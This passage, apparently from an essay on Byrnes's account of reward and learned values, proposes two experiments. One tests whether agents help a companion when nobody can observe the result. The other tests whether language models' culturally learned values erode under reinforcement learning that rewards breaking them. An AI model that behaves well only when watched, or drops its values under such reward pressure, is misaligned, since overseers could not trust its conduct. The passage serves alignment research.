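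Byrnes's July revision implies that kindness depends on what the reward targets, and that phobias depend on pausing updates to gut reactions. An experiment could test this with four groups of agents. The reward would depend on either a companion's visible behavior or the agent's belief about the companion's welfare, and updates to the agent's gut reactions would either continue or be paused. The researcher would then test whether the agents help a companion when nobody can observe the result, and whether they still avoid a harmless object that was once dangerous. If pausing alone makes agents kinder, Byrnes was wrong to revise his view.

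*Values learned from culture should erode under continued reinforcement learning that rewards the agent for acting against them.* Byrnes would expect this, while optimists would expect the values to hold or erode only slightly. Researchers could start with language models like those in *Value Drifts*, add increasing amounts of reinforcement learning, and vary how strongly the reward conflicts with the models' original values. They should test the models in unfamiliar situations as well as on the rewarded tasks, because a model could learn to break a rule in one setting and still follow it elsewhere.
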